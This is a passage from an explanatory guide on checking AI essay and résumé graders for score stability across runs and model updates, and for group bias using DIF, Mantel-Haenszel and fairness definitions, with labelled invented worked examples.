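To estimate the variances, the college could have 150 students write on three questions each, then score every essay at least twice. The repeat scores are needed to separate the most complex interaction from pure error. The essay-scoring study *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) had 14,400 scores, covering 300 people, two tasks and 24 combinations of scoring components, but it couldn't separate the two because it had only one score for each combination.

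### How much the task matters

A large person-by-task variance is realistic. According to Peh and colleagues, the most important finding from applying generalizability theory to performance tests was that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they are given. This dependence may matter most for students whose placement is in doubt. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes earlier studies of an older scoring engine in elementary schools, where struggling writers needed more tasks or more ratings than other pupils to get acceptably reliable scores.

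In the grader's defense, a teacher who marks one essay has the same problem, and placement by a single essay was probably never very dependable. But the usual reason for stopping at one essay was the time teachers needed to mark a second, and the AI grader removes most of that work. A second essay would still take another 40 minutes of each student's time, which seems reasonable if a wrong placement would set the student back a semester.

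### Why zero temperature doesn't guarantee the same score

A language model produces text piece by piece, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks a less probable one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable piece, so the same essay should get the same score every time.

In practice, a model may not repeat its scores even at zero temperature. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, explains that this setting removes the deliberate randomness but not quite all variation. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the model's arithmetic. If "3" and "4" are almost equally probable, a tiny change can switch which one the model picks. When the model writes an explanation first, one changed word early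 on can lead to a different explanation and a different score. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) names another cause, the routing in models that send each piece of text to only some of their internal components. In consistency tests at zero temperature, Casabianca and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama model always repeated its scores but GPT-4 did not.

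Some models don't allow a temperature of zero. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had OpenAI models grade the same 23 students' programming homework five times. With GPT-4.1, which allows zero temperature, 65% of students got the same total every time, and no student's totals differed by more than one point. With GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, only 13% got the same total every time, and one student's totals differed by five points. The models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

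Other tasks have produced much steadier scores. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports that repeated scores from the same model agreed with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of .89 to .97, even at a temperature of 1. The models' agreement with human raters was much lower, at .56 to .75, and combining several runs added little because the models mostly repeated the same errors.

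Zero temperature can also make a score look more certain than it is. Suppose the model gives a probability of 51% to a 4 and 49% to a 3. At zero temperature it would return a 4 nearly every time, but at a higher temperature it would return a 3 about half the time, showing the college that the essay is borderline. It would therefore be sensible to run some tests at a higher temperature, even if the college uses zero for real placements.

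### Another wording or another model

Kishore works through an example in which three models score 120 written requests from learners of English. Each model scores every request five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric. The data are simulated, so the results illustrate the method and aren't measurements of real models. Runs of one model with one wording agree at about .93, which most people would call excellent. But if the scores need to hold for any suitable model and wording, the coefficient for one run is .74. Four more runs with the same model and wording raise it only to .78, while four runs in total, split between two models and two wordings, raise it to .88.

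Real models can score the same essays very differently. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Differences between essays and their topics accounted for 60% of the variance in scores. Another 17% came from some models being harsher than others, 14% from models disagreeing about which essays were better, and 8% from differences between runs. The harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient model's. Much of the variation between runs came from using a temperature of 0.7.

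Sunkavalli also reworded the rubric for 11 of the models. In Portuguese, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient hardly changed, with about 3 of the 55 pairs switching places. In English, about 12 pairs switched. A college that picked the grader closest to its teachers' standard might therefore have picked a different one with a differently worded rubric.

If the college will use only version 2.1, generalizability theory lets a tester treat the model as fixed, which means that the model's own preferences among essays count as part of what the score measures. In Kishore's example, this raises the coefficient for three models and four wordings from .93 to .98. The higher figure is legitimate, but it supports a narrower claim about what those particular models would conclude, and that claim no longer applies once the models are replaced. Whether their preferences match the rubric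 is a question for the scoring inference.

Neither Kishore nor Sunkavalli estimated how much a person's score depends on the task. Each learner in Kishore's example writes only one request, so any luck with the topic counts as ability. Even the .74 would therefore be too high for judging the learners themselves.

### File formats and sources: the 2022 personality audit

Applicants rarely know that a résumé's format could affect their score. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested Crystal and Humantic AI, two commercial systems that predicted job applicants' personalities from résumés and online profiles. They recruited 94 graduate students, submitted different versions of each student's materials and correlated the scores. They required a correlation of at least .90, a common minimum for tests that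 inform decisions about individuals. The ranges below cover the different personality traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | .82–.92 | .98 or higher |
| Adding a LinkedIn link to the résumé | Not tested | .08–.69 |
| Using the LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé | .23–.53 | .18–.71 |
| Scoring the same résumé a month later | Identical scores | .96 or higher |
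| Scoring the LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | .53–.87 | .23–.77 |

In a few cases, Crystal's "steadiness" score roughly doubled or halved when the same résumé was submitted as a PDF instead of plain text. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI apparently took its information from LinkedIn and ignored the résumé. Once it had processed a résumé, it also returned the same personality profile for any later document containing the applicant's email address, even one that was otherwise blank.

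Factors other than unreliable scoring may explain some of the low correlations. People may have edited their LinkedIn profiles over several months, and a résumé and a profile differ in content. The participants were also technical students at one university, and correlations tend to be lower in a group of similar people. But both systems let employers compare an applicant scored from a résumé with one scored from LinkedIn, and that comparison is valid only if the two sources give the same person similar scores.

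The experiments took place in 2020 and 2021, so they don't show how either product works now. Audits of current language models have found different problems. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. When a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it picked. Asking for a numerical score generally distinguished qualified from less qualified applicants better than asking for a pass or fail, so employers should also test the form of the question.

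*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) examined nine recent models that rated answers to behavioural interview questions. Across 4,600 ratings, scores were unreliable on retesting, and the models used a five-point scale as if it had only about two points. Using so few points can make a bad scorer look consistent. In an invented example, if a model gave 90% of applicants a 4 and the rest a 3 at random, two runs would still agree on 82% of applicants.

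### Would the same interview answer get the same decision?

Alsayed's study is mainly about whether a system should decide at all when its decision depends on how an answer is worded. It used AI-generated interview answers, each in three wordings, from 60 scenarios in software engineering, customer support and operations. Each scenario had a good answer, a bad answer and one with too little information. A system could advance the applicant, reject them or defer the decision.

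Alsayed compared four systems. The first averaged numerical scores. The second classified the evidence for each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. The third did the same and also checked that its quotations appeared in the answer. The fourth added the stability rule, which deferred all three wordings if they meant the same thing but received different decisions. The table shows the final test on 216 answers.

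| System | Made a decision | Decisions that differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | 71% | 3 of 154 |
| Evidence classification | 93% | 9 of 200 |
| With quotation check | 90% | 8 of 195 |
| With stability rule | 85% | 7 of 184 |

The stability rule held back 11 decisions in this test. Only one of them had differed from the reference judgment, but there were few errors left to catch. In an earlier round, the rule held back 26 decisions, of which 11 (42%) had differed from the reference, compared with 14% of all decisions before the rule was applied. An unstable decision therefore seems to be a reasonable sign that a person should look at the answer, though not proof that the decision is wrong.

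In all ten deferrals that had agreed with the reference, the system advanced two wordings and deferred the third, so the rule deferred all three. A less strict rule might have kept the majority decision. Most of the reference judgments also came from the same model family that wrote the answers, so agreement with them doesn't establish that a decision was right.

The design has a gap that is easy to see with generalizability theory, because each system judged each answer only once. When two wordings led to different decisions, the cause could have been the wording or just a different run. An employer that repeats the test should score each wording several times to separate the two effects. It should also use several questions, since three versions of one answer can't show how the applicant would have answered a different question.

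The rule would be awkward to use on real applicants, because each gives only one answer. The employer would need an AI to reword that answer, which could change its meaning. Even in the study, only 46 of the 72 sets of wordings in the final test counted as equivalent. The method is probably more useful before hiring starts, to measure how often wording changes a decision.

### Trend scoring: has the model changed, or have the students?

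Suppose the average placement score falls from 3.6 one year to 3.1 the next (these figures are invented). The new students may be weaker writers, or the AI grader may have become harsher. The grader's agreement with teachers in the first year can't show which explanation is right.

Testing programmes deal with this in human raters by trend scoring, which means rescoring a fixed set of old answers in each period. Casabianca and colleagues recommend it for language models too. The college could keep 100 essays from the first year. If their average was 3.5 then and is 3.2 now, the grader has become harsher by about 0.3 points, because the essays haven't changed. The other 0.2 points of the fall are due to the students, or to harder questions if the college has changed the pool.

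A new version might raise some essays' scores and lower others' while leaving the average unchanged, so the college should also count how many of the 100 essays cross from a 3 to a 4 or back, and check whether any group of students is affected more than the rest. Casabianca and colleagues advise updating the essay set if the student population changes, so that it stays representative. The college should also keep the essays private so that they don't end up in a later model's training data.

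A small set of essays is enough to detect a big change in scoring. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that rescoring 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Tracking agreement with human raters also revealed large shifts, but less efficiently, and it didn't show whether scores had gone up or down.

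### What a silent update does to the evidence

The five shifts went in both directions. Scores rose by 45 points out of 1,000 from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. A 133-point drop would be about two-thirds of a point on the college's scale, enough to move many students from a 4 to a 3. Sunkavalli used models on a cloud platform, so some of the difference could have come from how the platform ran them, but a customer would see the same change in scores either way.

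If the vendor replaces the model without telling anyone, the college's evidence is about a model that no longer grades its students. The new model may be better or worse. In Sunkavalli's study, agreement with human scores clearly rose after two of the changes and fell after two others. The college can't tell which happened to its own grader, because its agreement figures, edited-essay tests and variances all came from the old model's scores, as would any study of how well those scores predict course papers.

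Some of the evidence still applies to the new version, because the teachers' review of the rubric and their marks on the sample essays and the students' later course papers didn't depend on the model. If the college has saved the essays and the marks, it can run the new version on them and recalculate most of its results without asking any student to write again. Sunkavalli's whole study, with more than 110,000 requests to the models, cost about $460. The college would still have to decide whether the new results are good enough under any rules its certificate sets for updates.

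The college can't do this unless it knows that the model has changed. The contract should therefore require the vendor to name the exact model version and give notice before changing it. The college should also rescore its fixed set regularly in case the vendor doesn't give notice, and store the old version's scores while that version is still available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English essays, which prevented the planned English comparison with its successor.

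## Testing whether equally able people from different groups get equal scores

A grader that gives the same work the same score every time can still penalise one way of writing, and the overall agreement figures may barely show it. If the invented college's grader takes off half a point for foreign turns of phrase, most of the students who lose it will have learned English as a second language.

*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026) lists the Standards' four views of fairness. Fair treatment means giving every student comparable conditions, such as 40 minutes and a working computer. Access means letting everyone show the ability being tested, so a student who can't type should be able to dictate. Lack of measurement bias means equally good writers get equal scores, whatever their group. Finally, a score should support a valid interpretation for each individual, including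 people whose circumstances no group label describes.

A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able people from different groups get different results on it. DIF concerns only measurement bias. A DIF analysis won't reveal that one student's screen reader crashed, and it takes people's present ability as given. *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement* (Johnson and McCaffrey, 2023) cites Gipps and Stobart, who question whether an impartial test is fair when pupils had unequal educational opportunities before it.

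### Raw gaps and matched gaps

Suppose 70% of the college's native English speakers get a 4 or above, but only 50% of its second-language students do. (All figures for the college in this section are invented.) The grader may still be giving equally able students equal scores, though many people would suspect it of bias.

Suppose there are 300 native speakers and 300 second-language students, and in both groups 30% of the weak writers pass, 60% of the average ones and 90% of the strong ones. If the native speakers include 50 weak, 100 average and 150 strong writers, 210 of them (70%) pass. If the second-language students include 150 weak, 100 average and 50 strong writers, 150 of them (50%) pass. The whole gap of 20 percentage points comes from the different mix of ability. A gap in pass rates, which employers often express as an impact ratio, therefore doesn't establish that the scoring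 is biased.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

Analysts call the group they are concerned about the focal group, and the group they compare it with the reference group. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts the members of both groups by ability into levels called strata, then compares the two groups' pass rates within each stratum. The table shows results for 100 students from each group in each stratum, with second-language students as the focal group. This example assumes for now that the college has a trustworthy measure of ability.

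| Writing ability | Reference: passed | Reference: failed | Focal: passed | Focal: failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 70 | 20 | 80 | 1.71 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 48 | 52 | 1.63 |
| High | 90 | 10 | 84 | 16 | 1.71 |

The odds of passing are the number who pass divided by the number who fail. In the low stratum the odds are 30/70 for the reference group and 20/80 for the focal group, so the reference group's odds are 1.71 times as high. The method pools the strata into a single odds ratio, α. Peh and colleagues give the formula:

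α = Σ(A<sub>k</sub>D<sub>k</sub>/N<sub>k</sub>) / Σ(B<sub>k</sub>C<sub>k</sub>/N<sub>k</sub>)

In each stratum k, A and B are the numbers of reference-group students who pass and fail, C and D are the same counts for the focal group, and N is the total number of students. The top sum is (30 × 80 + 60 × 52 + 90 × 16)/200, or 34.8. The bottom sum is (70 × 20 + 40 × 48 + 10 × 84)/200, or 20.8. The pooled odds ratio is 34.8/20.8, or 1.67.

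ETS converts this ratio to the scale on which it measures the difficulty of questions:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln(α) = −2.35 × 0.515 = −1.21

A negative value means that the task favours the reference group. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, set out the three categories that testers use to interpret the size, ignoring the sign:

- Category A (negligible): below 1, or not significantly different from zero.
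- Category B (moderate): at least 1 and significantly different from zero, but either below 1.5 or not significantly greater than 1.
- Category C (large): at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

With 600 students, the standard error of the college's D-DIF is about 0.45, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2.1 to −0.3. The interval excludes zero, so the result is in category B, but it includes both negligible and large differences.

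Testers apply these categories to single questions on long tests, where one moderately biased question hardly changes anyone's total. The college scores only one task, the essay. If second-language students had passed at the same rate as the native speakers in their stratum, 180 of the 300 would have passed instead of 152. A moderate difference could therefore put 28 students in the wrong course, and the college may want a stricter limit than ETS would use for one question.

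Equal pass rates can hide the same problem. Suppose the focal group had 50 weak, 100 average and 150 strong writers, who passed at the focal group's rates in the table. Then 184 of the 300, or 61%, would pass, compared with 60% of the reference group. Anyone looking only at the totals would conclude that the grader slightly favoured second-language students, even though they passed less often than native speakers in every ability stratum.

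### Using the full scale from 1 to 6

Passing or failing is only part of what the scores show. To compare average scores within strata, Maeda and Lu use a standardized mean difference. (It compares two groups of people, unlike the earlier statistic of that name, which compares a machine with human raters.) The calculation is

difference = Σp<sub>k</sub>(m<sub>Fk</sub> − m<sub>Rk</sub>)

where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of the focal group in stratum k, and m<sub>Fk</sub> and m<sub>Rk</sub> are the average scores of the focal and reference groups in that stratum. Dividing the result by the pooled standard deviation of the scores gives the effect size. If half of the focal group is in the low stratum and scores 0.1 lower than its matches, 30% is in the middle and scores 0.2 lower, and 20% is at the top and scores 0.4 lower, the difference is −0.19. With a standard deviation of 1 point, that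 is just past the lower limit for a moderate difference (0.17) and short of the limit for a large one (0.25). Both categories also require statistical significance.

The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss group differences that change direction between strata. Suppose each stratum has 100 people from each group. In the low stratum, 30 people in the reference group and 40 in the focal group pass. In the middle stratum, 60 in each group pass, and in the high stratum, 90 and 80 pass. The pooled odds ratio is exactly 1 and D-DIF is 0, even though the grader passes weak second-language writers more often than comparable writers in the reference group, and strong ones less often. Testers call this pattern nonuniform DIF.

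Logistic regression can detect it. The model is

ln(odds of passing) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>θ + β<sub>2</sub>G + β<sub>3</sub>θG

where θ is the measure of ability and G is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. If β<sub>3</sub> is zero but β<sub>2</sub> isn't, one group has the same advantage at every level of ability. If β<sub>3</sub> isn't zero, the advantage depends on ability. An ordinal version of the model handles all six scores. The college would do well to use it, because a language model that avoids extreme scores may treat weak and strong writers quite differently.

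### What should the college match students on?

All of this assumes that the college knows how well each student writes. If it had a perfect measure of that, it wouldn't need the grader. In practice, it has to choose a matching variable, an imperfect measure for identifying equally able students, and a bad choice can hide a real bias or make an unbiased grader look biased.

Testing programmes usually match people on their total score on the test that contains the question. Hutchinson and Mitchell explain in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019) that this total is often the best available measure of the ability the question is meant to test. Analysts can also drop the questions they flag and recalculate the total, which helps if most of the questions are unbiased.

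Matching people on their total score doesn't work if an AI grader produced the whole total. Suppose each student writes three essays, and the grader takes half a point off every essay by a second-language student. A student whose essays each deserve a 4.5 gets 4s, so the analysis matches that student with native speakers whose essays deserve a 4. Both groups then average 4 on each essay, and none of the essays shows DIF. Matching on the AI's total can only reveal an essay on which the bias is larger or smaller than usual. If there is only one essay, the total is the score being tested, so the comparison can't reveal any bias.

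Matching on human ratings avoids this problem but introduces the raters' own biases. If the teachers also take off half a point for foreign phrasing, the grader's bias again disappears from the results. If only the teachers do so, a fair grader will seem to favour second-language students by half a point, and the vendor might "correct" a bias that doesn't exist. Johnson and McCaffrey's definitions don't solve this, because they use the true rating as the true score, including any prejudice that all the raters share, and assume that randomly assigned human ratings are fair.

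Even unbiased ratings can produce a false result, because they contain random error. Suppose the native speakers' true ratings average 4, the second-language students' average 3, and a single teacher's rating has a reliability of .70 within each group. Native speakers rated 4 have an average true rating of 4. Among second-language students, more of the 4s are too high because of random error, and the average true rating of students with a 4 is 3 + .70 × (4 − 3), or 3.7. A fair grader would score these students 0.3 lower, on average, than native speakers with the same teacher rating, and the college would wrongly conclude that the grader was biased. Averaging two teachers' ratings would reduce the false gap to about 0.18, which is another reason to have two people rate at least some of the essays, as Johnson and McCaffrey require.

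A simpler check avoids this trap by comparing the machine's average with the human average on the same essays, separately for each group. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* gives 0.10 standard deviations as an example limit for flagging a difference. But a grader that squeezes scores towards the middle can fail this check while treating equally good writers alike. Suppose the true average is 4 for native speakers and 3 for second-language students, and the grader keeps three-quarters of each score's distance from 3.5. The machine averages will be 3.875 and 3.125, so the grader appears to penalise native speakers by 0.125 points and favour second-language students by the same amount. With a standard deviation of 1 point, both differences exceed the limit. This grader needs to be fixed by restoring the spread of its scores, not by adjusting one group's scores.

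The table compares four ways to find equally able writers without relying on the AI's own total or on one teacher.

| What to match on | Main advantage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average of several teachers' ratings of the essay | Contains less random error and uses the rubric | All the teachers may share a bias |
| A separate test with fixed right answers | Doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the essay | It may measure grammar or reading more than writing, and its questions may be biased |
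| Teachers' ratings of the student's other writing | Doesn't depend on one topic or one day | Some students may have had help, and the teachers' biases remain |
| The same essay in two versions | Both versions have the same writer, so there is no need to estimate ability | It tests only the features that somebody thought to change |

The separate test can also mislead if it leaves out a skill that the essays require. Suppose second-language students at the college do well on grammar questions but have had less practice in organising an argument. Native speakers with the same grammar score would write better essays, and the analysis would show DIF even if every essay got the right score. Maeda and Lu found something similar in school tests, where many of the words they associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests covered on purpose. Experts therefore have to work out what caused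 a difference before anyone calls it bias.

Comparing two versions of an essay extends the perturbation tests that the college already runs, and name-swap audits of résumés use the same idea. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to test whether writing style alone changes a model's grades in mathematics, programming and essays when the model has no information about the student. Style should hardly matter to a mathematics grade, so any change there is easy to interpret. In an essay, style may be part of the quality, so teachers would first have to agree that the two versions deserve the same score.

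The college should probably match students in two ways that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as the average of three teachers' ratings and a separate reading and writing test. It should also edit some essays to add or remove foreign phrasing. If all three methods show second-language students losing points, bias is a much more likely explanation than flawed matching. If only one does, the college should investigate that method before changing the grader.

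### Bias in raters, features and decisions

Differential rater functioning means that a rater is harsher or more lenient towards one group's work than towards equally good work by others. The college could look for it by having several teachers mark the same essays, then checking whether any teacher marks further below the others for second-language students than for native speakers. According to Peh and colleagues, evaluation frameworks treat an automated scorer as one more rater, so the college can analyse the AI grader in the same way. The comparison can reveal a rater that differs from the rest, but not a bias that all the raters share.

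Differential feature functioning means that one of the measurements behind a score works differently for equally able people from different groups. In speech scoring, for example, LaFlair and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Psychometrics for Digital-First Assessments*, explain that most speech recognition systems are not trained on second-language speakers. The software may misrecognise accents that people understand easily, and the speakers can then lose marks for its mistakes. Checking only the final score could miss this if another feature favoured the same speakers. The college's language model has no separate features to inspect, but if it reports marks for organisation, evidence and grammar, the college can run a DIF analysis on each mark.

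Differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) extends DIF from scores to automated decisions. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, replace the measure of ability with a "fair attribute", meaning one or more characteristics that people can justifiably use for the decision. An algorithm shows DAF if

Pr(D = 1 | W, G = focal) ≠ Pr(D = 1 | W, G = reference)

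where D = 1 means that a person gets the decision in question, such as an interview or a place on a course, W is the fair attribute and G is the group. In other words, people with the same justifiable characteristics have different chances because of their group.

Suk and Han tried this on data from 11,532 American kindergarten pupils. They trained an algorithm to predict which pupils would repeat the year, using 60 variables, including gender, race, ethnicity and poverty. Their fair attribute was a summary of each child's scores on tests of reading, mathematics and general knowledge. They then varied the cutoff, which is the predicted probability needed for the algorithm to recommend repeating the year. At cutoffs up to .40, pupils with similar test scores but from different groups had different chances of repeating, according to most of the methods they used. Above .40, these differences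 were no longer statistically significant. They concluded that a higher cutoff could remove DAF. But a higher cutoff also leaves fewer repeaters to compare, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

The result depends on which characteristics count as fair. Suppose an employer's résumé screener penalises career breaks, which mothers take more often than other applicants. If the employer includes unbroken employment in W, the screener may show no DAF against women, because the analysis compares women who took breaks only with men who did too. If the employer leaves it out, the screener shows DAF. Statistics can't be used to decide whether a career break is relevant to the job. Suk and Han advise researchers to choose the fair attribute using knowledge of the subject, and a reviewer should ask the employer to defend the choice.

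### Fairness definitions that conflict

Johnson and McCaffrey set out three formal definitions of fairness in terms of the machine score M, the group G and the true score T:

- Independence: M doesn't depend on G. Both groups get the same distribution of scores.
- Separation: M doesn't depend on G among people with the same T. Equally good essays get the same scores, apart from random error.
- Sufficiency: T doesn't depend on G among people with the same M. A 4 means the same thing for both groups.

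They reject independence as a fairness criterion for tests because forcing equal scores would be unfair to a group that really writes better. They consider both separation and sufficiency reasonable. Separation has the same form as the definition of an item without DIF.

An imperfect grader usually can't satisfy both when the groups differ in ability. Suppose the grader passes 80% of students who deserve to pass and 20% of those who don't, in both groups, so its pass-or-fail decisions satisfy separation. Of 100 native speakers, 60 deserve to pass, and the grader passes 48 of them and 8 of the other 40. Of 100 second-language students, 30 deserve to pass, and the grader passes 24 of them and 14 of the other 70.

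| | Native speakers | Second-language students |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving students who pass | 80% | 80% |
| All students who pass | 56% | 38% |
| Passing students who deserved it | 86% | 63% |

Sufficiency fails because a second-language student who passes is less likely to deserve it than a native speaker who passes. The college could fix this by raising the cut score for second-language students, but then fewer of the deserving students in that group would pass and separation would fail. It could satisfy independence by passing more second-language students, including some it would reject if they were native speakers. A more accurate grader would reduce the conflict between separation and sufficiency but not their conflict with independence.

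Training can push a grader towards sufficiency at the expense of separation. Suppose an engine can detect from phrasing that a student learned English as a second language, and such students receive lower ratings on average. The engine can reduce its average error by scoring all their essays slightly lower. Strong writers in that group then lose marks because their phrasing resembles that of weaker writers.

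Researchers found such conflicts half a century ago. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, Richard Darlington compared four definitions of a fair test in 1971 by asking how strongly each allows scores to correlate with group membership. If ability correlates at .20 with membership and .70 with test scores, the four definitions allow scores to correlate with membership at about .29, .20, .14 and 0. The strictest, which allows no correlation, is equivalent to independence. The one that gives .14 corresponds to separation, because scores then differ between groups only because ability does. Work on such definitions nearly stopped after 1976. Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of them, wrote in 2001 that the field had never agreed on a method for deciding whether a test is fair.

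Suk and Han's results show a similar conflict. The share of pupils whom the algorithm would hold back differed between groups at every cutoff, including those where they no longer found DAF. They say researchers should prioritize the kind of fairness that matters most in the context. For the college's scoring inference, that is separation, since the claim is that an essay gets the score it deserves. Teachers on the credit-bearing course may care more about sufficiency. The college should report both, because a reviewer who sees only one could easily think the grader has no fairness problem.

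### Group differences in language-model scores

A July 2026 study found that, among essays human raters had put in the same band, a language model gave higher scores to speakers of some first languages than to speakers of others. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 scored essays. The model marked 12,100 TOEFL essays by people with 11 first languages. Human raters had scored the essays in 2006 and 2007, but the public data give only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

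Within the same band, German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers scored higher on average than Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers. The average difference was 0.21 points for low essays, 0.33 for medium ones and 0.30 for high ones. Gaps of this size matter near a cut score. Among essays that human raters scored 4 or above, the model gave at least a 4 to 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

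Gayed found that the number of training essays from each language didn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly the same number (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers lower than average for their band and Spanish speakers higher. Gayed considered two other explanations. The model may respond to features of writers' first languages that the rubric doesn't count, or the bands may be so wide that writers in the same band aren't equally good.

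The second explanation fits the data well. Human raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band and only 17% of Japanese speakers' essays. A group with many strong writers probably has more of its "high" essays near 5 than near 4. Ranking the 11 languages by their share of high essays gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generously the model scored them within bands (the rank correlation is about .96 from Gayed's figures). But a model that recognised first languages and moved each essay towards its group's average would produce the same order, so the pattern doesn't show that the model treated the groups equally. The original half-point ratings, which the public data leave out, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

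Gayed also describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more lenient than human raters towards all four language groups. The leniency was greatest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations. The model's training essays came from the same collection and were written by speakers of the same four languages, which may partly explain the result.

Other work has found no such differences. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT sort 8,479 chat messages from group tasks into categories such as sharing information. Its coding was consistent with human raters' coding across gender and racial groups. This is reassuring for similar tasks, but marking an essay involves more judgement than sorting a short message. Hao and colleagues also point out that consistency with human raters isn't the same as fairness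 in the Standards' sense, which requires scores to have the same meaning for every group.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes an experiment in which researchers told ChatGPT 3.5 the race, income and school of imaginary eighth-grade pupils. The model gave lower scores when the description mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing public school. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. The college can reduce this risk by removing names and personal details before the grader sees an essay, although this leaves the essay's phrasing unchanged.

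Some of these models were trained on scored essays and others were only given instructions, and all of them have newer successors, so the results don't indicate the size or direction of any gap the college's grader would produce. Casabianca and colleagues note that developers' efforts to remove bias from their models vary in how well they work for any particular use, so the college has to check its own set-up even if a vendor says the underlying model's biases have been removed.

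### Small groups, overlapping groups and missing information

According to Maeda and Lu, a DIF analysis needs hundreds, if not thousands, of people in each group. Few colleges have that many students in each group they are concerned about. Suppose every cell in the worked example had half as many students, with the same pass rates. D-DIF would still be −1.21, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2.5 to just above zero. The result would no longer be statistically significant, so the rule would put it in category A, "negligible", only because the college had tested too few students. A reviewer should ask for the interval and refuse to treat category A as a pass if the interval includes a harmful difference.

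The college could combine several years of results if the grader stays the same, or rescore old essays with the new version if it changes. It could also use statistical methods for small samples. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes one that is less sensitive to small samples than traditional tests. Empirical Bayes methods generally use the results for all groups to move each group's noisy estimate towards the overall pattern. This can make an unusually large problem in a small group look smaller than it is.

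Combining groups makes the samples even smaller, but testing each group separately can miss bias. Suppose the grader scores second-language women and native-speaking men 0.3 points too low, and second-language men and native-speaking women 0.3 points too high. If the four groups are the same size, these errors cancel out when the college compares women with men, or second-language students with native speakers. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) extends DAF to look for such combinations. The college can't test every combination, and if it tests dozens, a few will look significant by chance. It would be better to choose a few in advance, based on what teachers and students think might go wrong.

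Often the college won't know which group a student belongs to. Some people prefer not to say, and they may differ from those who do. In the chat study, Hao and colleagues left out people who had not reported a gender or race and those in categories with few members. That is understandable when only 35 of 431 participants were Black and 32 were Asian, but the results don't cover the people left out. An employer usually knows even less about applicants and might guess their ethnicity from their names.

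Wrong guesses about students' groups make bias look smaller. If the true gap is 0.30 points and 20% of the people under each label belong to the other group, the measured gap is 0.18 points. The college would do better to ask students for their group after they finish the essay, and explain that the grader won't see their answers. If too few reply, it can still compare the scores of two versions of the same essay, which doesn't require knowing anyone's group.

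### How Duolingo checks its English test

Duolingo has to take first-language bias seriously because people around the world take its English test. Its process starts with the human scores that train the automated grader. According to LaFlair and colleagues, two language-assessment experts trained on the rubric score each response, and a lead grader settles large disagreements. Developers then train the grader and check its accuracy on responses they had set aside. In 2019, the first version of the writing grader agreed with the average human score at a kappa of .82, compared with .79 between two humans. An average is easier to match than a single rating, so this doesn't show that the grader was as good as a human rater.

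LaFlair and colleagues also want a DIF analysis of the automatic grades, which compares grades across groups of test takers after controlling for proficiency. They warn that some features may carry information about a person's group, apart from any bias the grader learns from its human raters. DIF analysis also checks the work of Duolingo's human reviewers, who look for biased content before a question goes live. If many questions still show DIF, the review isn't working. For fairness, Duolingo's responsible AI standards, described by Burstein and colleagues, list wider access, accommodations, representative data and avoiding algorithms known to be biased.

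Duolingo is better placed than the college to match people by ability, because some of the tasks in its test, such as completing a text or finding an answer in it, have fixed right answers. Matching people on those tasks would keep the writing grader's own scores out of the matching variable. The comparison would still be imperfect, since people from some countries may have practised reading English far more than writing it. Matching on the total test score would partly hide any bias shared by all the automatic writing and speaking grades. A college that accepts the test for admission should therefore ask Duolingo which scores it matched people on, as well as how many tasks showed DIF.

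## Checking predictions, cut scores and the decisions built on them

Suppose the college's grader now gives equally good essays equal scores, whoever wrote them. The college still doesn't know whether students with a 4 can write the longer, researched papers that the credit-bearing course requires, or whether placing students by score does them any good. These are the extrapolation and decision inferences, and rescoring essays can't support either of them. The evidence has to come from what happens to people afterwards. (All figures for the college and for the hypothetical employers in this section are invented.)

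### Choosing what the score should predict

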